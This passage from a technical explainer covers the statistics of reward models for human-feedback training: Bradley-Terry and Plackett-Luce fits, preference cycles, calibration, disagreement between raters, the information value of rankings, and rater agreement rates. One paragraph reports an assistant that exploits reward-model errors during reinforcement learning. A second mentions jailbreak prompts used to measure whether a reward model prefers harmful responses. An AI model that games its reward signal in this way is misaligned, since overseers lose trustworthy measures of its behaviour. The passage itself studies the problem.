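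Reward models may have the same problem, but this is uncertain because Arena gives one score to a whole model, while a reward model scores a single response to a single prompt. Bakshi and colleagues offer the extension only as a hypothesis, though a plausible one. Training data often mix pairs of responses from one assistant, which are the most similar, with pairs from different models. If raters judge the similar pairs more decisively, a reward model trained on the mixture would overestimate some small differences.

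The Bradley-Terry model puts responses in a consistent order, but a rater's choices can still form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the scores of A, B and C are 1.5, 1.0 and 0, a rater who compares each pair once will produce a cycle about 17% of the time through noise alone. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in the choices of AI judges at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Bradley-Terry can produce rates this high with scores like those in the example.

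The model rules out cycles in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies AI judges, suggests that such cycles can arise when differences are too small to notice one at a time, or when each response wins on a different quality. For example, if each version of an email drops one more sentence, raters might slightly prefer each version to the one before, but still prefer the original to the last version because half the content is gone.

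The clearest statistical evidence comes from choices made by AI models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices were more inconsistent than sampling noise could explain in every combination of model and data set tested. In human votes, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early chatbots whose Arena results form a majority cycle, though chance would produce some cycles where pairs have few votes. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) found fewer signs of cycles in votes from people using real applications than in Arena's votes. All the human evidence is about whole models, so it is little help in estimating how often cycles occur among responses to one prompt.

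The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve to turn score gaps into choice probabilities, but a normal curve usually works about as well. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results, citing a 1958 comparison on typewriter carbon papers. They differ when one response is much better than the other. If both curves are scaled to give the better response a 62% chance of being chosen at a score gap of 0.5, then at a gap of 5 the logistic curve predicts that about one rater in 150 picks the worse response, and the normal curve about one in 1,100. Reward models therefore learn large gaps from a few surprising answers, some of which are just wrong clicks. Researchers have since tested the logistic shape against what people would pay for a better response.

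The training loss adds up the pairs as if they were independent. At Anthropic, about 20 prolific raters supplied roughly 80% of the early data, so thousands of choices reflected the habits of the same few people. On Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that the variation in the 2024 votes was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. This dependence doesn't necessarily shift the scores, but it makes them look more certain than they are. Pairs taken from one ranking are also dependent because they record a single act of sorting. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the ranking as a whole.

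The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is on the screen, a condition known as Luce's choice axiom. Suppose the screen shows A, B and a near-copy of A with the same score. The worths are 4.48, 2.72 and 4.48, so B's predicted share falls from 38% to 23%. But if raters chose B because it was short, a second copy of A gives them no reason to switch, so B should keep about 38% and the two copies of A should split the rest. Bakshi and colleagues tested AI judges on menus of three responses. The near-copy took its votes mostly from the response it resembled, but the shift in the odds was modest, and within a single prompt it was clear for only two of the four judges. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because there is no third response.

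### Do the percentages come true?

A reward model can be useful even if some of these assumptions are false, as long as its predictions are about right. The standard check is calibration. Among all pairs where the model gives one response a 62% chance of being chosen, raters should choose that response 62% of the time.

Bai and colleagues ran this check on Anthropic's reward models. They held back 35% of the data, grouped the held-back pairs by score gap, and counted how often raters had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a model trained only on helpfulness choices, the results followed the logistic curve very closely. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness choices, they lay slightly above the curve, so the model was a little under-confident, meaning that raters agreed with it more often than it predicted.

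This is good evidence that the formula works for one team's raters and the range of responses they judged. Reinforcement learning goes beyond that range because it searches for responses that score higher than any in the data. To study this, Bai and colleagues split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained assistants against one model while tracking the other's scores. The two models' average scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, a sign that the assistant was exploiting errors. The team also found that accuracy fell when both responses were good.

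A reward model can misjudge unfamiliar text even without reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other was fluent but had subtle mistakes. The reward model scored the fluent one much higher. Its training data came from raters who judged only model-written text, so it had probably not learned to judge the researchers' own writing.

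A calibration curve also averages over pairs, so opposite errors can cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with weather forecasts. If it rains on 20% of days in one group and 40% in another equal-sized group, a forecast of 30% for every day is right on average but wrong for both groups. A reward model could likewise be over-confident about tone and under-confident about missing facts, and still look well calibrated overall.

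Thies and colleagues also measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark mentioned earlier, in which a reward model has to find the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but not always. The relationship between calibration and accuracy was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints, where a small error makes the whole response wrong. Because each question has one right answer, the benchmark tests whether confidence corresponds to correctness, not how raters' choices would split.

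### Raters who want different things

A prediction that 62% of choices will favor A could mean that each rater wavers between A and B, or that 62% of raters firmly prefer A and 38% firmly prefer B. The data look the same in both cases. Thurstone designed his law for one observer who judges repeatedly, but he thought it could safely be extended to a group that was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features.

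In Bradley and Terry's 1952 example, two judges tasted pork roasts from hogs on three diets and disagreed about which they preferred. Each judge made 15 comparisons.

| Diet | Wins, judge 1 | Wins, judge 2 | Wins, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Judge 1 disliked the first diet and judge 2 liked it best. The pooled results are close enough that a statistical test finds no difference between the diets.

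Carelessness is the milder kind of difference between raters because it shrinks the gaps between scores without changing the order of the responses. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the model that multiplies the score gap by a number for each rater, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who behaves as Bradley-Terry assumes.

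The order of the responses can change when raters have different aims. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if such raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry training orders the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against all the others.

In Bradley's equations, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Only the total number of wins counts, regardless of which opponents the response beat. A response with more wins gets a higher score.

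Suppose ten raters judge the emails. Six care most about brevity and prefer B, then A, C and D. Four care most about the deadline and prefer A, then C, D and B.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 100% | 47% |
| D | 0% | 40% | 0% | – | 13% |

B beats every other response by 60 to 40, so it would win a series of majority votes, but the Borda count puts A first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these percentages gives scores of about 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B, and −0.1 and −1.5 for the other two. From these scores, the model predicts that 69% of raters choose A over B, but only 40% did.

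A is arguably the better winner, since no rater put it lower than second and four raters put B last. But the rule that picks A came with the loss function, and no one chose it. It also rewards raters for misreporting their preferences. If the six had claimed to prefer B, then D, then C, with A last, B would have had the most wins.

When choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the scores also depend on which pairs the developer collects. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest set of choices that does fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the ten raters had mostly compared A with B, B would have received the highest score. When choices do fit the model, the mix of pairs affects only how quickly training finds the scores.

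The Borda rule can also ignore how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. The majority would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. To use invented numbers, if 80% of users lose 1 point by reading about it and 20% gain 20 points, the average gain is 3.2 points. But the choices go 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant, so the response that mentions it gets a Bradley-Terry score 1.4 lower. Averaging absolute ratings would favor the mention, provided that users' ratings reflected what they stood to gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only choices can always recover the order of the averages, even with unlimited data. This does not make the average the right target, because, as they point out, a system that follows the most extreme preferences could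 be dangerous.

They tested the theory on Anthropic's data, where some raters chose the more helpful response and others compared responses for harm. A reward model trained on both kinds of choices gets no information about which question each rater was answering. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick an assistant into misbehaving.

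| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores and cautious use | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores, and the assistant's reward is a value near the bottom of that distribution. A response that helpfulness raters would score high and harmlessness raters would score low has a wide distribution, and so a low reward. This halved the failures but lowered accuracy by two points. The method can't distinguish dangerous responses from divisive ones, so it would penalize both.

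More recent work mostly changes how to summarize the choices. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the choice probabilities with any suitable machine-learning method, then computes whichever ranking score the user wants. A developer who uses the average win rate, or Borda count, has therefore chosen it deliberately. The method is built for leaderboards of whole models, so a reward model would need a version that can score new responses. Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters to Arena's model to account for related models and ties, which roughly halved the errors in the odds between related models. The order of the leaderboard hardly changed, and they could not establish that the improved odds carried over to newly released models.

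None of these methods can identify the groups of raters who made the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

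## How much more does a ranking of four to nine responses tell than a single choice?

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but it gives less information than 36 separate choices would. Most of the pairs follow from the others, and if the rater misreads one response, the mistake can affect all eight of its pairs.

### Pairs and bits

K responses form K(K−1)/2 pairs. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A rater can put K responses in K! = K × (K−1) × … × 1 different orders, so a complete order contains at most log2(K!) bits.

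| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 12.3 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 |

Three of the six pairs, A over B, B over C and C over D, determine the full order of the four shortened emails. If a rater judged all six pairs separately, there would be 64 possible sets of answers, and 40 of those contain a cycle. A ranking can produce only the other 24.

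The number of bits in a ranking also puts a lower limit on the rater's work. Even with the most efficient method, sorting four responses can take five comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19. Carefully ranking nine responses is therefore much less work than making 36 separate comparisons, but much more than making one.

The figures are upper limits on what a reward model can learn, because they include noise. The order of two almost equally good responses still adds a bit to the record, but most of that bit is chance.

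### The Plackett-Luce model

The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to whole rankings takes its name from the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of picks. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of each pick is the response's share of the remaining worths, where worth is again e raised to the power of the latent score. The worths of A, B, C and D are 4.48, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the ranking A, B, C, D has this probability:

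1. A is the best of four: 4.48 / 8.57 = 0.523
2. B is the best of B, C and D: 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.665
3. C is better than D: 1 / 1.37 = 0.731
4. All three together: 0.523 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.254

With two responses, the rater makes only one pick, and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. The formula also fits Thurstone's picture of noisy impressions. If a rater forms one impression of each response, with Gumbel noise, and sorts the responses by those impressions, the rankings have exactly these probabilities. A rater who picked out the worst response first and worked upward by the same rule would produce this ranking with a slightly different probability, 0.247.

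Multiplying the six Bradley-Terry probabilities for the same four emails gives a lower number, 0.221. This is the probability that six separate choices, each with fresh impressions of both emails, would all agree with the ranking. A third of the time, such choices contain at least one cycle, which no ranking could produce. In a ranking, the rater uses the same impression of A in every comparison. If A beat B, that impression was probably good, and the chance that A also beats C rises from 82% to 88%.

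### When splitting a ranking still gives the right scores

Although 0.221 is the wrong probability for the ranking, a developer can train on the six pairs as if they were independent and still get the right scores. This works because under Plackett-Luce a rater ranks A above B exactly 62% of the time, whatever else is in the list. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives the formula for this probability, which is the same as in Bradley-Terry. Training on pairs adjusts each score gap until the predicted share of wins matches the observed share. The method ignores the dependence between the pairs, as *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) notes, but that dependence doesn't change those shares on average.

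The argument holds only if all the pairs from a complete ranking are used. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) found that splitting complete rankings into pairs works about as well as fitting the whole ranking, but that splitting partial rankings can be inconsistent, meaning the scores stay wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose a developer keeps only neighboring pairs because the others seem redundant. If a rater puts C between A and B, the pair A and B is dropped. This happens more often when A beat B than when B beat A, because A is usually further from the middle. In the emails example, A would win 59% of the remaining contests with B instead of 62%, and the fitted gap would be too small. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) shows how to weight the pairs from partial rankings to avoid such errors.

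The accuracy of scores from split rankings also depends on the shape of the raters' noise. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) cites a 2014 result that no consistent way to split rankings exists for random utility models in general, which assume that people choose by noisy impressions. Plackett-Luce is a special case in which consistent splitting is possible. If the noise has another shape, the scores will be somewhat off.

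A statistician who needs independent pairs can use each response only once, as *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does. The four emails then give two pairs, such as A with B and C with D, and nine responses give four. This makes sense for a significance test, but it discards comparisons that would be useful for training.

Analysts must also decide how to handle ties. OpenAI dropped them, but *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) extended Plackett-Luce to rankings with ties and to rankings of only some of the items. The accompanying software also adds a few imaginary contests against an invented item, so that an item that never loses still gets a finite score.

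### InstructGPT's loss

OpenAI split each ranking into pairs for training. The loss for one prompt is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over all the pairs in its ranking. For the ranking A, B, C, D and the scores above, the average is 0.25, and most of it comes from pairs with close scores.

Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one data set, and the reward model overfit in a single pass, fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data. They explain that each of K responses would then take part in K−1 separate updates. With nine responses, the model would learn from the same text eight times in one pass, and their reward models already overfit when trained for several passes. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together as one item in the batch, with 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs per batch. This improved accuracy on held-out data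 a lot.

The change also saved computation. Most of the computation goes into running the network on each response to get its score. Once the network has scored nine responses, calculating the 36 differences between pairs of scores takes almost no extra computation. In the shuffled version, the network would have to process each response up to eight times.

Averaging gives every prompt the same weight, whether its rater ranked four responses or nine. This is cautious, since the longer ranking contains more evidence.

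### Which comparisons teach the most

Fisher information measures how much a choice adds to the precision of an estimate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one choice between two responses gives p(1−p) units of information about the gap between their scores, where p is the probability that the rater picks the better one. After n choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × p(1−p)). The last column shows how many choices it takes to reduce the standard error to 0.5.

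| Pair | Score gap | p(1−p) | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.235 | 17 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 0.197 | 20 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 0.149 | 27 |
| B and D | 2.0 | 0.105 | 38 |
| A and D | 2.5 | 0.070 | 57 |

Comparing two responses of similar quality gives more information because the outcome is uncertain. If everyone prefers response A to response D, one more vote for A barely changes the estimate of how much better A is.

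*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that random pairs, the usual choice in training assistants, often produce redundant comparisons. It proposes a method based on Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar records, and picks the pairs expected to add the most information. This method did better than random pairing with far fewer judgments. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) applies similar reasoning to rankings, choosing which lists of K answers to send to raters under a fixed budget.

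But close pairs are also the hardest to judge. The formula allows for inconsistent choices, but it assumes that raters judge every pair equally carefully. If raters struggle so much with A and B that their choices reflect only half the real gap, the information in each choice falls to about a quarter of its previous value, or 0.06. That is less than a choice between A and D provides. Whether close pairs are worth collecting therefore depends on how well raters can judge them. Meta reported that its raters for Llama 2 agreed less often on similar responses.

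When ranking responses, raters spend most of their effort comparing those next to each other in the order. Pairs far apart take almost no extra effort to compare, but they add little information.

### What a ranking is worth in separate choices

The same measure applies to rankings. For any pick, it is the sum of p(1−p) over all the responses on offer, where p is now each response's chance of being picked. A choice between two equally good responses gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and picking the best of m equally good responses gives 1 − 1/m. A ranking is a series of such picks, each from the responses that remain, so ranking four gives 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92. That is as much as 3.8 separate pairwise choices, although the ranking orders six pairs. Ranking nine gives as much as 12.3 choices, although it orders 36 pairs.

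Splitting the ranking into pairs loses a little more information, about 6% for four responses and 12% for nine. Allowing for the dependence between pairs, a split ranking of four gives as much information as 3.6 single choices, and a split ranking of nine gives as much as 10.8.

The table compares formats that each require a rater to read 36 responses. The last column assumes that the Plackett-Luce model holds, that the responses are equally good, and that the rater takes equal care throughout.

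| Task | Prompts covered | Pairs obtained | Worth in separate choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Pick the best of four | 9 | 27 | 13.5 |
| Mark the best and worst of four | 9 | 45 | 32 |
| Rank four | 9 | 54 | 34.5 |
| Rank nine | 4 | 144 | 49 |

Ranking four responses gives roughly twice as much information per response read as choosing between separate pairs, and ranking nine gives nearly three times as much. The gain comes entirely from reading fewer responses. A rater who ranks nine may need 19 mental comparisons, but the ranking is only as informative as 12.3 separate choices, because the rater looks at both responses afresh for each separate choice. Ranking is therefore efficient when reading is slow and comparing is quick.

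Picking only the best of several responses gives little information for the reading it takes. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters saw the start of a passage with four continuations and chose one. That gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise choices but takes twice as much reading as one pairwise choice. Picking the best from any number of responses never gives as much information as two pairwise choices. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proved that, under the Plackett-Luce model, the minimum number of judgments needed to rank a set of items doesn't fall as groups grow if people name only each group's winner. Ranking the top m of each group makes learning about m times faster. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that, in simulated driving and moon-landing tasks, an algorithm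 learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a pick of the best of five.

### What the theorems guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave the first detailed analysis of InstructGPT's method. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, which is like training only the last layer of a network. With n prompts judged, they bounded the error in the learned weights:

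- For pairwise choices, the error is at most a constant times the square root of (d + log(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- For rankings split into pairs, the bound has the same form, and K does not appear in it.
- For rankings fitted whole with Plackett-Luce, the bound has an extra factor of K².

These bounds are upper limits on the error, and Zhu and colleagues say that theirs is probably loose in K. Read as actual errors, they would mean that a ranking of nine is no better than a single choice, and that fitting it whole is up to 81 times worse than splitting it. But Zhu and colleagues proved that with enough data the whole-ranking fit has the smaller error. In their simulations, with rankings of four and nine and up to 500 samples, it was more accurate than splitting, and the difference was larger for nine.

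Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the first guarantee that improves with longer rankings. The three earlier bounds they list, including that of Zhu and colleagues, all get worse as K, the number of responses ranked, grows. Their algorithm chooses which responses to show in each round, favoring those whose scores are most uncertain. After T rounds, its shortfall from the best possible assistant shrinks in proportion to d/√(KT). They also proved that no method can do better than d/(K√T) in the worst case. Going from two responses to nine lowers their guaranteed error by a factor of 2.1, as 4.5 times as many pairwise rounds would. That 4.5 is less than the 12.3 calculated above, but a guarantee has to cover unfavorable cases.

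The bound for the split version was slightly tighter than the one for whole rankings. The split version also did slightly better in their tests, partly because it avoids an approximation in choosing which responses to show. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues had the opposite result. Since both differences are small, a developer can reasonably choose whichever loss is easier to run.

All of these results assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Lee and colleagues tested their algorithm on 5,000 prompts from each of two real data sets and found that longer rankings helped, up to the seven responses they tried. A reward model generated the rankings, so the test did not include the difficulty a person would have ranking seven responses.

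*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) used rankings made by an AI model instead of a formula. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by its progress on a task. The researchers trained on the whole rankings, on the same rankings split into pairs, and on single pairwise choices. The methods performed about equally well. In each of three tasks, at least one ranking length matched or beat the pairwise methods, but this is a lenient test because rankings had three chances to do so. The researchers chose the images at random, so some lists probably contained near-duplicates that were hard to rank.

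### What long rankings cost

Zhu and colleagues cite advice from decision research to ask people for preferences among no more than seven options, a limit that OpenAI's longest rankings, of nine responses, exceeded. Raters could use the scores they had already given as a rough order, but they also answered up to 11 yes/no questions about each response. A rater with nine responses could therefore give more than 100 scores and answers before starting to rank. In a voluntary survey, 18 of 19 raters said they enjoyed the work, and six found it repetitive.

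A rater can usually spot the best and worst responses but may order the rest carelessly. If someone ranks nine responses and places the middle five at random, the order of ten of the 36 pairs is random. These pairs don't favor any response, but they pull the fitted scores closer together. The Plackett-Luce model can't represent this because it assumes that raters make the fifth pick as carefully as the first. OpenAI's encouragement of ties would help here if raters used ties when they stopped caring about the order.

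Long rankings also cover fewer prompts, which was Meta's main reason for collecting pairs. A ranking gives more information about the responses to its own prompt, but a reward model has to score answers to requests it has never seen. A thousand rankings of shortened emails would not teach it much about poems. The calculation of 12.3 choices leaves this out, since it measures how well the scores of those nine responses are known. OpenAI's trouble with overfitting also suggests that covering more prompts matters, because extra pairs from one prompt behaved partly like repeated data.

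Nobody seems to have published how long raters take to rank four to nine chatbot responses. Ouyang and colleagues reported no average time. A clock in a screenshot of their interface reads 5 minutes 39 seconds on page 3 of 11, but the screenshot may be from a demonstration.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 raters took about 57 seconds on average to give a preference judgment, not counting long pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses to a difficult request took 419 seconds. Also marking the good and bad passages in both responses raised the total to only 455 seconds, which suggests that raters spend most of their time reading and thinking rather than recording the answer.

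If a choice between two responses takes 419 seconds, a ranking of four is worth the time when it takes less than about 25 minutes, or 3.6 times as long. Raters should manage that easily, because they read only twice as much text. A ranking of nine would have to take less than about 75 minutes, and would still cover only one prompt.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which experts spent 21 minutes giving feedback with a tool for comparing groups and 21 minutes with one for comparing pairs. The agents trained on group comparisons earned 60.9% more reward on average and did better in seven of ten sessions. The sample was too small for statistical significance, and the group tool had its own visual display, so the test compared interfaces as well as formats.

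### Marking only the best and the worst

The choice researcher Jordan Louviere developed best-worst scaling, in which the rater sees a small set, usually four items, and marks only the best and the worst. For the emails, the rater would mark A as best and D as worst. Those two marks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

Marking only the best and worst of four responses leaves the middle two unordered, which loses less information than a count of bits suggests. The rater gives 3.6 of a possible 4.6 bits, but in the measure used above, marking the best and worst of four equally good responses is worth 3.6 separate choices, against 3.8 for the full ranking. When two responses both land between the same best and worst, they probably made similar impressions, so their order is mostly chance. A developer who split this partial ranking into its five known pairs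 and trained on them would get slightly wrong scores. For the emails, the better response's share of wins would come out at most 2.4 percentage points too high.

The best evidence for best-worst scaling comes from work on the emotional tone of words and phrases. According to *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, a summary of research by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, ten ratings of each term were about as reliable as a best-worst design with three judgments per term. The best-worst design used 70% fewer judgments, but each one involved four terms, so raters saw each term 12 times, compared with ten for the ratings. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but it would matter a great deal for responses of several hundred words, where best-worst scaling would save time on deciding but not on reading.

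## Which format gives the least noisy labels?

Comparisons probably give less noisy labels than ratings, but the agreement rates people usually cite can't show this because they come from different tasks, raters and rules about ties. Experiments in which some people compared things and others scored the same things provide better evidence, and in those the advantage depends on the task.

### Where the noise comes from

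Two raters, or one rater on two occasions, can give different answers for at least six reasons.

| Source of noise | Pairwise choice | Ranking | Absolute rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's own inconsistency | Can flip the label | Can misplace a response against several others | Usually moves the score by a point |
| Real disagreement between raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different uses of the scale | No scale to misuse | No scale to misuse | The main weakness |
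| Growing stricter over time | Cancels out | Cancels out | Lowers every score |
| Order of presentation | Can favor one side of the screen | Can favor some starting positions | The last response can affect the next score |
| Nearly equal responses | Forces a guess if there is no tie option | Forces several guesses | Allows equal scores |

Differences in how raters use the scale add the most noise when different people score the responses being compared. Suppose a lenient rater would give email A a 5 and email B a 4, and a strict rater would give A a 3 and B a 2. Both think A is better, but if the strict rater scores A and the lenient one scores B, B gets the higher score, 4 to 3. The problem mostly disappears when one rater scores both, as in HelpSteer2, because that rater's strictness affects both scores.

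A rater who grows stricter during a session gives lower ratings all afternoon, but this doesn't affect a choice between two responses read together. A change in criteria does affect the choice, because a rater who comes to care more about brevity will start choosing shorter responses more often. To watch for this, OpenAI's summary team included the same kind of comparison in most batches, a summary from its baseline model against one by the post's author. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This check between batches would probably miss a rater who tires every afternoon and recovers overnight. Anthropic's pool of raters itself changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think it probably improved.

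The order of the responses matters most when they are close in quality. Suppose a rater favors the response on the left as if its latent score were 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this rater picks the left one of two equally good responses 55% of the time. With A on the left and D on the right, the same bias only raises A's chance from 92% to 94%. Randomizing the sides turns this bias into a little extra noise.

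A developer has to show the same rater the same pair again later to separate that rater's inconsistency from real disagreement between raters. The agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published are between different people, so they reflect both.

Some variation in raters' choices is useful because Bradley-Terry training uses it to infer the size of the score gap between two responses. If raters guess evenly when forced to choose between equally good responses, the reward model correctly learns over many similar pairs that the gap is about zero, though this takes many labels.

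### What the published agreement rates measured

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Raters with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| OpenAI summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| OpenAI summaries | Raters with each other, on the training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Raters who produced the training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT | Separate raters who produced none of it | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
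| Anthropic | Researchers with raters | about 63% |

The table is not evidence that Anthropic's raters were worse, or that InstructGPT's rankings were as reliable as the summary project's pairwise choices.

The mix of pairs has a large effect on these rates. Within the summary project alone, agreement ran from about 65% for the least proficient raters comparing two summaries from the same reinforcement-learned model to about 85% for the best raters comparing a model's summary with a person's. That range is wider than the spread of rates in the whole table. With the four emails, a developer could report very different rates from the same raters by choosing different pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two raters would agree 86% of the time on A against D, 53% on A against B, and 68% on average over all six pairs.

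The raters differed too. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's separate group of raters without a screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than the main raters, who had taken one, possibly because of the responses they saw. Agreement also depends on whom the raters are compared with. Anthropic's 63% is how often raters agreed with researchers, on about 320 examples. Bai and colleagues suspected these examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

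The way ties are counted can change an agreement rate by ten points or more. The summary team left out comparisons in which either person had no preference. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs, at least one of them calls 20 pairs equal, and they agree on 60 of the other 80. Leaving out the 20 gives 75% agreement, counting each as half an agreement gives 70%, and counting them as disagreements gives 60%.

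Two people who guess on a two-way choice agree half the time, but for ratings, chance agreement depends on how much the scores bunch up. For example, if 70% of scores were 4, 25% were 3 and 5% were 2, two raters who scored at random in those proportions would match 55% of the time. That mix has about the same average as HelpSteer2's coherence scores. With it, agreement of 72.6% would be 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 45% for a two-way choice. A fair test would collect both formats on the same responses. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference comes close, since it added preferences to responses that already had ratings.

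### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement understates how reliable a single label is, because two people disagree whenever just one of them is wrong. A simple model turns one into the other:

1. Suppose that one response in each pair is really better, and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the other rater.
2. The two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is a = p² + (1 − p)².
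3. This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², so p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (a = 0.726), so each label is right about 84% of the time (p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2).

A label that is right with probability p carries 1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits of information. At 84% accuracy this is 0.37 bits, so it takes nearly three such labels to carry as much information as one label that is always right, which carries one bit.

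| Agreement rate | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |

The assumptions are unrealistic, partly because researchers and hired raters are unlikely to make mistakes at the same rate. In the first row, if Anthropic's researchers were always right, 63% agreement would mean the raters were 63% accurate, and a label would be worth 0.05 bits instead of 0.20. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with raters 77% of the time. The formula would then make the raters more accurate than the researchers who trained them (90% against 84%), but the error bars are wide enough that this could be chance.

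Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose the right answer is obvious for half the pairs and raters guess on the rest. Two raters would then agree 75% of the time and each would be right 75% of the time, but the formula would estimate their accuracy at 85%. In general, if difficulty varies and raters do no worse than chance on any pair, 72.6% agreement is compatible with any average accuracy from 72.6% to 84%, and the formula gives the top of that range.

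Raters can also agree because they made the same mistake. Two people who skim the original email will both miss the deadline that B dropped, and their matching labels will look accurate. Bai and colleagues report that their raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work, although clicking a link would have revealed the problem.

Finally, some comparisons may have no right answer. If 84% of people prefer one response and 16% sincerely prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree about 73% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. But some disagreement comes from oversight or unclear criteria. The summary team's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase may come from people giving way in the discussion.

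The summary project offers a rough check on the formula. Its raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with the researchers equally often, which implies that raters and researchers were each 83% accurate. If errors are independent, the majority of three raters should be right 92% of the time and match a researcher 78% of the time. The team measured 77%. If every pair had been either obvious or a coin flip, a majority vote would not have raised agreement. Independent errors therefore describe the data fairly well, although a population whose preferences split 83 to 17 on every pair would produce the same numbers.

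The team still usually collected one label per pair, which gives more information for the same number of labels. Three raters give at most 0.69 bits in total if they all judge the same pair, but 1.04 bits if each judges a different pair.

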